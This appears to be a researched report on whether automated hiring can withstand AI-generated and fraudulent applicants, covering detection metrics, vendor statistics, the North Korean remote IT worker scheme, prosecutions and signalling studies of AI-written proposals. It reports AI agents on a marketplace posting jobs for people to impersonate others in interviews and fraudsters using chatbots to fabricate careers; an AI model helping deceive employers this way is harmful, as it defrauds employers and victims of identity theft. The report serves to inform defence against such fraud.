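# Can Automated Hiring Withstand AI-Generated Applicants?

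## AI-generated applicants and the steps of an automated hiring process

An AI-generated applicant is a job applicant whose identity, documents, appearance, voice or answers come wholly or largely from artificial intelligence, usually with a human operator. Automated hiring is the use of software, increasingly language models, for work that recruiters used to do by hand, such as sorting applications, marking tests and running first interviews. The two have grown together, as job seekers can now produce a tailored application in seconds and employers who receive hundreds of them for each vacancy have turned to software to read them.

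Whether automated hiring can withstand AI-generated applicants depends on what the applicant has faked, the step at which the employer checks, and how many honest applicants the employer will turn away to stop one dishonest one. A coding test may expose a résumé that inflates someone's programming skills, but it won't reveal that an applicant is using someone else's passport. Wrongful rejections matter because an employer could keep out every fake applicant by rejecting everyone.

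### Five kinds of applicant

Most applicants who use AI are real people with true work histories who want help with writing. CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of 3,207 candidates in the British charity sector said they had used AI for an application, up from just under half the year before. But in a survey by Software Finder, a software-comparison site, half of the hiring professionals regarded an "AI-enhanced" résumé as a form of fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake candidates, AI resumes increasingly infiltrate hiring processes*. Employers who take that view will count a large share of ordinary job seekers as fraudsters, and their figures for "fake applicants" should be read with that in mind.

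A real person applying under their own identity may also use AI to overstate their abilities, by inventing experience or reading out a model's answers during an interview.

An impostor worker gets or holds a job using the identity of another real person, who may have had it stolen or lent it for a fee. The deception needs no advanced technology. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of an online marketplace where AI agents can pay people to do tasks, describes four postings that sought someone to assume another person's professional identity. The most explicit offered a native English speaker $60 an hour, for an estimated 30 hours, to do every interview and then handle daily contact with the team. A related posting from the same source drew 72 applications.

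A synthetic identity combines real data, such as a genuine national insurance or social security number, with an invented name, date of birth and work history. No real person has that name and number together, so nobody will complain that a thief has taken their name.

Finally, a software agent can find vacancies, fill in the forms and submit them with little human involvement. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes job-application tools ranging from browser extensions that fill in a form with one click to products that handle the whole submission. In *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad* (Royle, 2026), Daniel Chait, chief executive of the hiring-software company Greenhouse, says job seekers can pay about $20 for a tool that applies to every job on the company's platform. The average vacancy there draws around 254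 applicants. The person using such an agent may well be real and qualified, but the employer can no longer tell from the application whether that person wants this particular job.

The categories overlap, since a software agent can apply on behalf of an honest accountant or a synthetic identity, and surveys tend not to separate them clearly. Greenhouse surveyed 198 recruiters and 373 hiring managers in the United Kingdom, Ireland and Germany for *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026). According to FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing*, 35% of recruiters had seen exaggerated CVs in the previous year, 32% had seen candidates using AI during interviews, and 25% had noticed that the person in the interview did not match the applicant. Only the last concerns identity, so a "candidate fraud" figure that combines all three is a poor measure of the number of impostors.

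### From the advert to the first months of work

A remote hire usually runs through the steps below, though employers vary the order and skip some of them.

| Step | What software commonly does | What the employer wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Drafts the advert and sends it to job boards | Who is interested |
| Application | Collects the form and résumé and copies their contents into a database | What the applicant claims about name, history and skills |
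| Screening | Scores, ranks or filters the applications | Whether the claims fit the job |
| Test | Sets tasks and marks the answers | Whether the applicant can do the work |
| Interview | Books the call; in an AI interview, also asks the questions and writes a report | Ability and judgement, and whether the person fits the résumé |
| Identity and work-authorisation checks | Reads an identity document, compares its photograph with a live face, searches official records | Whether the identity exists, belongs to the applicant and carries the right to work |
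| Offer | Produces the contract and collects a signature | Whether the applicant accepts the terms |
| Laptop and payroll | Creates accounts, tracks the delivery, sets up payment | Where the worker is and who receives the money |
| First months | Records sign-ins and activity on the device | Whether the person who passed the checks is the one doing the work, and does it well |

The screening model, meaning the software that scores, ranks or filters applications, is often several programs working in sequence. Running a large language model on every pairing of applicant and vacancy is slow and expensive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes a common arrangement in which the language model extracts detailed requirements from job descriptions, or rewrites poor ones, while smaller and faster ranking models handle most requests. A language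 model can then compare several candidates and explain its ranking on each criterion. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites a design in which language-model agents handle the whole process, summarising, grading and ranking résumés.

Some research systems also use a language model to fill gaps in thin résumés before matching them to jobs. The review warns that this can turn a model's plausible guesses into "false biographical evidence". An applicant's résumé can then include false history that the applicant did not supply.

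*Better Together* (2025) defines a structured AI interview as one in which every candidate answers the same sequence of job-related questions, the software adds follow-up questions based on the answers, and the recruiter receives a written summary of the candidate's skills. The researchers tested the method on four real vacancies, which drew 4,323 applications, and invited every applicant to an AI interview. Only 1,108, about a quarter, completed it. The researchers note that completing the interview may reveal a stronger preference for the job. Chait makes the commercial version of this argument, saying that nobody would send out thousands of automatic applications if each one led to an interview they had to sit through. This argument holds only as long as a human has to take the interview.

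Employers test ability early and verify identity late, largely because of cost, since an employer with 254 applicants will not pay to verify 254 passports. In the United States, employers check work-authorisation documents later still, after the applicant has accepted an offer. Until then, the employer usually takes the name on the application on trust. Because only the person who turns up for a step is assessed in it, a strong test result, a fluent interview and a valid passport can come from three different people unless the employer deliberately links each step to the next.

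### How many employers use AI to hire

Published figures for 2026 range from under a fifth of employers to well over half, and much of the difference depends on who conducted the survey.

The highest estimates of AI use come from companies that sell hiring software. Hirevue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) draws on more than 3,100 hiring managers worldwide. Its summary, Hirevue's *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026), puts AI use at 43% for résumé screening, 40% for communication with candidates and just over 35% for assessments. The most recent numbers on interviews come from Greenhouse, which polled 1,347 people who recruit or manage hiring in Australia, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 52% already use structured AI interviews, and 73% either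 do or plan to within a year. Greenhouse recently bought a company that makes AI voice interviews, so it benefits from the impression that everyone is adopting them. However, its survey of 2,950 candidates, reported in Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, also suggests that AI interviews are common.

SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, found much lower use. In December 2025 it surveyed members of its research panel (its report gives the sample size as both 1,908 and 1,722). Of the respondents, 39% said their organisation used AI in human resources, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in human resources, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

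The lowest figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses of every size and has no commercial interest in the result. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those approached. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. Weighted by number of employees, the share was 32%. Wording matters here too, because until November 2025 the Census Bureau had asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), and a firm with an AI résumé filter could reasonably have answered no.

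The Census figure is lower than the vendors' figures because most firms are small and seldom hire, while the vendors survey people whose job is recruiting. Software will probably read an application for a remote job at a large company before a person does. It is less certain that software will also conduct the interview, because the 52% figure comes from a single source with a stake in the result.

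In a survey of about 1,000 American hiring managers by the careers site Resume Genius, only 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process*. But Greenhouse reports that 97% of applications never lead to a conversation of any kind. If a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list, the ranking effectively rejects everyone further down, even if a person formally makes the decision.

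### Three things an employer must establish

Through the nine steps, an employer needs to establish that the claimed identity is real, that it belongs to the applicant, and that the applicant has the claimed ability. Establishing the first two together is called identity proofing.

In a 2026 case from Tokyo, knowing one of these facts would have revealed little about the others. An applicant impersonated a real IT executive in a remote video interview, so a search for the name would have found a real person with a real career. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the applicant asked for fully remote work and withdrew when the employer required attendance in person, that a later check of the résumé showed the claimed identity was false, and that analysts found signs the video was probably synthetic only after the interview. The executive's career was not evidence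 of the applicant's ability, and the applicant might or might not have been a capable engineer.

An identity check doesn't show whether an applicant can do the job. A graduate whose face matches a valid passport may be unable to do it, and an impostor can do it well enough that a manager has no complaints.

### How to measure a check

Every check on applicants makes two kinds of mistake: letting a fake applicant through (false acceptance) and stopping an honest one (false rejection). Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them are fake, and a detector flags 80 applicants, of whom 40 are fake and 40 are honest.

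- The base rate is the share of applicants who are fake before anyone checks. Here it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of fakes who get through. Ten of the 50 did, so it is 20%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of honest applicants whom the check stops. That is 40 of 950, or about 4%.
- Recall is the share of fakes that the detector catches, 40 of 50, or 80%.
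- Precision is the share of flagged applicants who really are fake, 40 of 80, or 50%. A recruiter who rejects everyone on the flagged list will be wrong half the time.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so the same detector will have lower precision where fakes are rarer. Accuracy, the share of all applicants whom the detector labels correctly, is a poor guide because it also depends on the base rate. A detector that never flagged anyone would catch no fakes but would still be 95% accurate, because it would label 950 of these 1,000 applicants correctly.

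Most detectors give each applicant a score, and the employer chooses the score above which to act. AUC ("area under the curve") measures the quality of the scores independently of that cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly picked fake scores higher than a randomly picked honest applicant. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest applicants score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in five of the six possible fake-honest pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. A high AUC does not guarantee a good result at the employer's chosen cut-off. In this example, a cut-off of 0.45 would miss one of the two fakes and stop one honest applicant.

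The example assumes that somebody knows which 50 applicants are fake, but employers seldom know this. In Greenhouse's November poll, 90% of respondents said they believed they had turned away real candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated, and 34% said this happened often. These figures reflect impressions, not measured rates of false rejection, because rejected applicants rarely get the chance to prove they were real. False acceptance is just as hard for a company to detect, because an uncaught impostor looks like any other employee. Reliable error rates have to come from trials in which the researchers know beforehand which applicants are fake, for example because they made the fakes themselves.

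## How many applicants are fake, and who is behind them

An employer needs to know what share of applicants are fake to decide how strictly to check them, but nobody has a reliable figure. Published claims range from about 12% of the applications for one job to the 95% of résumés that a start-up founder attributed to North Koreans posing as Americans. The figures differ partly because people count different things. Many of the people counting also sell software for catching fakes.

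### Counts from real vacancies

The best-known count comes from Pindrop, an American company that sells tools for detecting deepfakes (synthetic or altered faces and voices). After its recruiters noticed odd sounds in remote interviews, Pindrop advertised for a senior back-end developer and ran its own tools on the candidates. Roughly 100 of the 827 applications, or about 12%, came from people using fake identities, as Morse reported in *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters* (2025).

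Computer Weekly's *Meet the deepfake fraudster who applied to work at a deepfake specialist* gives a different denominator for what appears to be the same vacancy. It reports that Pindrop received more than 800 applications, looked closely at 300, and found that over 100 of those used invented identities. If Pindrop picked the 300 at random, about a third of all applicants were fake. If it picked the 300 most suspicious and all the others were real, the share was about 12%. Neither account explains how the company chose. Both also rely on Pindrop's judgement of who was fake, and its software makes mistakes. In a demonstration for Computer Weekly, a test version flagged a real public-relations representative.

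The difference affects how often a detector's flags are correct. The detector in the earlier worked example catches 80% of fakes and stops about 4% of honest applicants. About 90% of the applicants it flags are fake if a third of all applicants are, but only about 72% if the share is 12%.

Pindrop has since published a broader analysis of its own applicants for engineering jobs, *Extending GitLab's Findings* (Shahbuddin and Halbert, 2026). It reports that one applicant in six showed clear signs of fraud and one in 343 had links to North Korea. A quarter of those with North Korean links used a deepfake in a live interview. The North Korean figures may represent very few people. If the 1,433 résumés that Pindrop flagged as suspicious are the one in six, there were about 8,600 applicants in total. About 25 of them would have had North Korean links, and about six of those 25 would have used a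 deepfake.

Shahbuddin and Halbert, who both work for Pindrop, conclude that AI-generated media makes up only a small part of impersonation. Pindrop built its interview product to catch deepfakes, so this is a notable concession, although the company now also sells the wider monitoring that they recommend. Pindrop's applicants are also unlikely to be typical. The company hires remote engineers, and its chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, told Computer Weekly that it was setting traps to attract and interview suspected impostors.

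### One job posting at a news organisation

The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology and does not sell detection software, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer. Losowsky (2026) describes reading them all in *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*. Several applicants shared phone numbers or email addresses with people who had different names. Answers about why they wanted the job followed the same four-sentence pattern, with each sentence summarising part of the advert or the organisation's website. One applicant claimed to have built The Markup's site.

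Honest applicants could produce some of these signs. Two real engineers who give the same job advert to the same chatbot may well get near-identical answers, and The Markup had not forbidden applicants to use AI. Shared phone numbers are harder to explain innocently.

Losowsky interviewed one applicant whose résumé had several warning signs but listed an employer where Losowsky knew someone. The contact confirmed that the person had worked there and recommended him highly. In the video interview, the man said he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, and that it was freezing there that day, although the temperature was 82°F (28°C). Losowsky later sent a screenshot to the contact, who replied that this was not the man the company had employed.

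Losowsky doesn't say how many applications were fake, so the case doesn't provide a base rate. It suggests that the rate depends on where an employer advertises. Within a day, The Markup removed the advert from three large job boards and relied on its own outreach, and few suspicious applications arrived after that.

### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys of recruiters produce more dramatic numbers, but they don't measure the share of applicants who are fake. In a March 2025 survey by Resume Genius, which Morse cites, about 17% of hiring managers said they had met candidates who used deepfake technology to alter a video interview. That figure is the share of managers who have ever met such a candidate, and it grows with the number of people each manager has interviewed.

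Suppose a share *p* of candidates use a deepfake, and a manager interviews *n* candidates. The chance that the manager meets at least one deepfake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If every manager has interviewed 100 people, 17% of managers will have met a deepfake when about one candidate in 540 uses one. If every manager has interviewed ten, the share must be one in 54. If one candidate in 100 uses a deepfake, 87% of managers who have interviewed 200 people can truthfully report having met at least one.

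The calculation assumes that managers recognise every deepfake and never mistake a poor connection for one. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold. Missed deepfakes would make the survey result too low, and false alarms would make it too high. Greenhouse's finding that a quarter of recruiters had noticed a mismatch between interviewee and applicant has the same weakness, though it does cover a fixed period of one year. The founder's 95% is one person's impression of the résumés reaching one company.

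Forecasts are even weaker evidence. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicts that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028. Computer Weekly estimates 45 to 90 million "deepfake candidate profiles" in 2025 by multiplying five million American hires a month by 12 months, three to six interviews per hire, and Gartner's forecast of one in four. This calculation applies a 2028 forecast to 2025, counts each interview as a separate profile, and assumes that every fake profile involves a deepfake.

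Companies that sell detection tools are often the only ones looking for fake applicants. Balasubramaniyan called his own view that employers need such tools "a biased answer". Commercial interest doesn't make a vendor's figures false, but neither vendors nor companies that find few fakes have much reason to publish low counts.

A representative count would start with a random sample of vacancies across industries, including both office and remote jobs. For each vacancy, researchers would investigate every applicant, or a random selection, to the same depth, including those who looked honest. They would need to check whether applicants were real without relying on a vendor's detector, for example by reaching the real owner of the identity through an independent route. They would also have to follow up on applicants who stopped replying. Finally, they would have to count people as well as applications,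 because one person can submit several. Shahbuddin and Halbert cite an investigation by the software company GitLab that found one North Korean worker using 21 personas.

Measuring rare kinds of fraud accurately requires large samples. At a rate of one in 343, a sample of 1,000 applicants would contain about three with North Korean links, but finding three would also be consistent with a true rate of one in 1,000 or one in 150.

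None of the published figures meets these conditions. Pindrop's counts make it plausible that a tenth or more of applicants for a remote software job on a large job board are using false identities. But the counts can't be used to estimate the share among applicants for nursing or in-office accounting jobs.

### How the North Korean scheme works

Investigators know most about the remote IT workers whom North Korea places in foreign companies under false identities. International sanctions restrict the country's trade, and the workers bring in foreign currency. The FBI's October public notice, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), describes thousands of workers in dozens of teams and estimates that the state receives 85–90% of the revenue they generate.

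*Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026), by Flare and IBM's security research group X-Force, gives the most detailed picture of daily operations. It analyses timesheets, browser histories, messages and recorded interviews from inside the scheme. Flare and X-Force don't disclose how they obtained this material, which makes their findings hard for others to check. They divide the people involved into recruiters, facilitators, IT workers and collaborators, with some overlap between facilitators and IT workers.

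Recruiters look for people to apply for jobs and do the work. In the recorded interviews, a recruiter told candidates that they would join an unpublicised start-up, be given a US-based profile, and spend most of the day applying to Western companies. Some candidates were confused when asked about adopting a more American name, which suggests that they did not know whom they would be working for. The person behind a false identity may therefore be neither North Korean nor aware of North Korea's role.

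Facilitators review the interviews and decide whom to accept. They also create personas and give each new worker a profile and a phone number. The worker then rewrites the profile's résumé to fit their own skills, so a résumé with a false name and career may still list some real skills.

Collaborators are usually Westerners who lend or sell their identities. They take drug tests, obtain passports and driving licences, pass background checks, complete employment forms and receive the company laptop at home. All of these steps can succeed because a real person with a real record completes them, even though that person won't be doing the job. Heiner, an investigator with the Security Alliance, describes a recent shift towards recruiting collaborators systematically, including some who don't know what they are joining.

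The workers spend much of their time applying for jobs. On freelance platforms, a worker may submit around 300 bids in a day and win about ten jobs, according to Flare and IBM X-Force. Other documents they found suggest a slower pace of 80 to 1,000 bids a month, again for about ten acceptances, with an average payment of $200 to $1,000. For full-time jobs, facilitators send anywhere from 30 to more than 120 applications a day, and some employ assistants to send more. At 100 a day, one facilitator would send 2,000 applications in 20 working days, about as many as eight average vacancies on Greenhouse's platform receive in total. A few hundred facilitators applying at that rate could noticeably raise the base rate of fake applicants for remote programming jobs, and rejection alone is unlikely to deter them because they lose so little each time.

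A full-time job often ends badly. Flare and IBM X-Force saw messages in which managers complained about poor work or had to walk the worker through routine tasks, and human-resources staff proposed performance plans. When the employer dismisses the worker, the collaborator mails back the laptop, the two discuss how to collect the last pay cheque, and the worker moves on to another identity.

The scheme has changed as employers and police have learned to recognise it. According to the FBI's October notice, teams now spread laptops across more homes, with fewer in each, so that one raid does less damage. They also subcontract to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, who apply for jobs, sit interviews or do the whole job for a fraction of the salary. The teams also target Americans under financial stress, paying them to appear on camera, verify identities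 or even provide urine samples and fingerprints.

In July, several governments issued a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). It tells employers to look for payment accounts in another person's name, requests for cryptocurrency, refusal to join video calls, unusually low rates, and signs that several people share one account. It also lists clumsy translation, but notes that language models can now produce convincing text. The alert adds that paying North Korean IT workers may break the law in countries including Japan, South Korea and the United States.

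Most of these signs also fit some honest freelancers. The FBI warned in its October notice that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives, and that blocking names associated with the scheme can hurt qualified applicants and victims of identity theft. If an employer used the example detector to look only for North Korean workers, and they were as rare as Pindrop's figure of one in 343, about 19 of every 20 people it flagged would have no connection to them.

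### How much money the scheme makes

Estimates of the scheme's size differ by a factor of three. In 2023, a United Nations panel put the number of workers at 3,000 to 10,000, according to Flare and IBM X-Force. The UN estimates that they earn $250 million to $600 million a year, according to Pindrop. The US Treasury puts their earnings at nearly $800 million for 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

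The UN revenue estimate works out to between $25,000 and $200,000 per worker per year if divided by the UN panel's estimate of the workforce, and the Treasury's works out to between $80,000 and about $267,000. American officials say that an individual can earn up to $300,000, so neither estimate is impossible, but the top of the Treasury range would mean that the average worker earns nearly as much as the most successful ones. The FBI estimates that workers and helpers keep 10–15% of revenue, which can't explain the gap between the two revenue estimates even if one counts total earnings and the other counts only what reaches the state.

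The sums in criminal cases are much smaller than the national estimates. The largest Morse mentions, from a December 2024 indictment of 14 North Koreans, is at least $88 million over six years, or about $15 million a year. Prosecutors may have found only a small part of the scheme, or the estimates may be too high. Court records can't settle this, because they cover only the operations investigators have uncovered.

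### Prosecutions of American helpers

American courts can't reach most of the workers, so the people who go to prison are mainly those who helped them from the United States. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes one of the larger cases. From about 2021 until October 2024, Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and their partners used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 companies, including many in the Fortune 500.

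Kejia Wang managed the American side, supervising at least five people who together kept hundreds of company laptops at their homes. Hardware attached to the laptops let overseas workers control them. The two men also set up shell companies to make the workers look like employees of legitimate firms and to receive their pay. The scheme brought North Korea more than $5 million. The two men and four other American helpers received nearly $700,000. The employers lost at least another $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One overseas worker also took export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor.

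The Justice Department's account mentions no deepfakes or chatbots. The scheme began before the release of ChatGPT and depended on stolen identities, real home addresses and American bank accounts.

Later cases follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026) reports that Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince were the seventh and eighth American laptop hosts sentenced in five months. In October, prosecutors announced charges against Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena, and several Chinese and North Korean nationals. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) puts the number charged at 14.

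| Defendants | Period | Employers deceived | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021–2024 | More than 100 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Matthew Knoot | 2022–2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | 18 months in prison |
| Erick Prince | 2020–2024 | More than 64 | Over $943,000 | 18 months in prison |
| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena | 2019–2026 | About 70 | Over $3 million | Indictment and arrest, no verdict yet |

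Helpers may earn very little. Knoot received $15,100 and Prince $89,000. The employers in Knoot's case spent more than $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid in wages. Prince's company supplied supposedly "certified" IT workers, so clients that relied on it to vet them were in effect relying on one of the fraudsters.

*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the October announcement also covered raids on more than 40 homes in Texas, where officers seized 187 laptops and other devices, or fewer than five per home. Two years earlier, searches in the Wang investigation recovered more than 70 devices from eight locations, or about nine per location. This rough comparison fits the FBI's observation that the teams now prefer smaller sites.

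### What AI contributes

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how North Korean workers used the company's model, Claude, to invent career histories, tailor résumés to job adverts, prepare answers for interviews and get live help during coding tests. But Anthropic estimates that about 80% of the use was consistent with already having a job. By task, 61% of the activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was server-side work.

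Anthropic concludes that the workers did not appear able to write code, fix bugs or communicate professionally without Claude. In its reconstructed examples, workers ask Claude to explain a database address, how to use Outlook, and a colleague's message about a picnic. If Anthropic is right, North Korea no longer needs to give workers years of elite training before they can hold a programming job, and each worker can probably hold several.

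This may not describe the whole workforce. The governments that issued the July alert say North Korean workers often have high-level IT skills, and Flare and IBM X-Force found that most had at least moderate English. Anthropic sees what people ask its model, so the workers who depend on it most will account for most of its records. Anthropic also says the workers satisfied their employers, but Flare and IBM X-Force saw managers losing patience. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that AI lets some people get jobs they could not otherwise do, and keep them at least for a while.

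In a March 2026 report on how attackers use AI, Microsoft says that one North Korean group used the application Faceswap to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide accents in interviews. The group also asked chatbots to list names from a given culture and the skills that job adverts required. It used versions of the same AI-generated photograph on some résumés for different people. Once hired, its workers used AI to translate messages, answer technical questions and keep a consistent tone with colleagues.

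Many legitimate employees use AI for the same daily tasks, so heavy chatbot use at work is poor evidence that someone is an impostor. The teams now pay Americans for services that AI can't provide, such as receiving a laptop at a home address or giving a fingerprint.

### Whether any applicant acts without a human

Tools that cost $20 can already apply to every job on a platform with little human effort. The job board Indeed counts bots that apply without genuine interest as fake applicants. A fully autonomous applicant would also have to sit the interview, pass the identity checks and do the work.

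No such applicant appears in the 2026 prosecutions, the two FBI documents, or the investigations by Microsoft, by Pindrop, and by Flare and IBM X-Force. Microsoft found early experiments with AI agents that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, but no large-scale use by attackers, which it attributes to unreliability and operational risk. In the fraudulent hiring Microsoft describes, people still chose the targets and ran the operation.

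Some evidence points towards more human labour. According to the FBI's October notice, North Korean teams pay freelancers to apply to jobs manually. A suspected deepfake candidate reapplied to Pindrop eight days after a first interview, and a visibly different person appeared at the second interview under the same name and credentials. Human help may be cheap enough that there is little reason to replace it. However, Microsoft's finding dates from March, and investigations might miss an autonomous applicant good enough to pass every check.

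### Other reasons to fake an application

Pindrop's figures suggest that North Korea accounts for a small minority of applicant fraud. If all the applicants Pindrop linked to North Korea were among the one in six who showed signs of fraud, they made up about one in 57 of that group. The true share may be higher, because subcontracting hides who is ultimately in charge.

Some people use fake applications to collect several salaries. A source quoted by AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes "call centers" where people do interviews using fake profiles. Because new employees spend their first 30 to 60 days mostly in orientation and training, an impostor can collect pay from perhaps five companies at once and may last until about day 90. Morse also mentions applicants who use deepfakes just to hold more than one job, and who might be able to do each job but not all of them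 at the same time.

Others are paid to take interviews for people who can't pass them. The employer interviews a strong candidate, but someone else does the job. Matt Moynahan, head of the detection company GetReal Security, told Computer Weekly about a large company where nobody noticed that the person who started work was visibly not the person who had interviewed.

Data theft can be a goal or a by-product. Morse reports that the security company CrowdStrike responded to more than 300 incidents involving one North Korean group in 2024, and that workers hired under false identities were behind more than 40% of them. Flare and IBM X-Force still judge that wages are the main aim. According to the FBI, most North Korean workers must record their screens to prove to their supervisors that they are working, so confidential material ends up on a machine outside the employer's control whether or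 not the worker means to steal it. Some workers later threaten to publish what they have taken unless the employer pays.

Job seekers can also be targets. While Losowsky was sorting applications, scammers used The Markup's logo and a similar email address to send applicants a fake technical test, then a fake contract and a request for bank details. The FBI says North Korean teams also post fake vacancies, often for small freelance jobs such as sitting an interview for someone else or keeping a laptop at home.

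## Judging ability when AI can write the application and answer the test

Most applicants who use AI are who they claim to be, but their applications may still reveal little about what they can do. Recruiters used to learn something from the effort an applicant had put into a tailored cover letter. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal.

### Why a costly letter separates applicants

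In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can judge ability they can't see directly, with education as his main example. An employer can see whether an applicant has done something difficult. This separates able from less able applicants only if the less able find it so much harder that it isn't worth it to them.

Suppose half of all applicants are able and worth $200 to an employer for a small job, while the other half are worth $100. A tailored letter costs an able applicant $20 in time and effort, because they quickly see what the job needs. It costs a less able applicant $120. If employers pay $200 to people who send tailored letters and $100 to everyone else, a letter raises an applicant's pay by $100. That is more than the letter costs an able applicant but less than it costs a less able one, so only able applicants write one, and employers are right to treat tailored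 letters as a sign of ability.

Now suppose a chatbot will write the letter for anyone for $1. Everybody sends one, and employers who can't tell the applicants apart will pay only the average value, $150. After the cost of the letter, an able applicant's earnings fall from $180 to $149, and a less able applicant's rise from $100 to $149. Writing the letter without the chatbot doesn't help the able applicant, because the result looks the same. The letter stops separating the two groups once it costs less able applicants under $100, even if it still costs able applicants less.

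### Two studies of Freelancer.com

The best evidence on whether this has happened comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers around the world bid for them with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the platform gave paying members a button that generates a proposal from the job advert and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who has used it. The company records clicks as well as text, so researchers could compare what workers wrote with how long they spent on it.

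Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. To measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, they had a language model answer nine questions about it and score each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions concerned the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and these counted double. The other four concerned general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal scored zero on the job-specific questions if less than 4% of it differed from another proposal by the same worker. They then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

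They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the advert and their application. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in price with the same effect on hiring as tailoring one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
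| Cut in price with the same effect on hiring as a reputation score one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | None measurable |

The later tailoring and price figures come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when the market had had about a year to adjust to the platform's writing tool.

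Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired.

Employers did not pay measurably more for general writing quality. This may explain why Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton had earlier found that a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers get hired without making employers any less satisfied. Galdin and Silbert regard that result as evidence against signalling. Correct grammar may make an applicant's real skills easier to see, whereas tailoring showed who had made an effort.

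After ChatGPT's release, tailoring stopped predicting who would do the job well. Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the old figure, and workers who spent longer on them got slightly lower scores. Scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer reflected effort. Employers couldn't see how much effort a worker had made, even though it still predicted good work.

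Galdin and Silbert also simulate what would happen if tailoring carried no information. They use data from before ChatGPT to infer each worker's ability and cost of doing the job, assuming that abler workers find it easier to write tailored proposals. They then rerun the hiring with employers who see only each worker's price, reputation, country and response time.

In this simulated market, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%. Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs and can no longer show employers why they are worth more. Employers are about as well off as before, since they pay less but get worse work.

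The simulation probably overstates the damage in the real market, because employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight. It also defines "ability" as only what a proposal used to signal, which is not the same as what a skills test measures. Actual winning bids fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but applicants per job more than doubled over the same period, which could lower prices by itself.

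Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied real outcomes on the same platform in the months around the launch of the writing tool, using 5.8 million bids for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between letter and advert. A word's weight is its frequency in the text multiplied by log(*N*/(1 + *n*)), where *N* is the number of texts and *n* is the number containing the word. The tailoring score is the cosine of the angle between the letter's and the advert's lists of weights, which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same words in the same proportions.

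Cui and colleagues compared changes in the letters of members who could use the tool with changes in the letters of those who could not. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously sent generic letters gained the most from access. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) then fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

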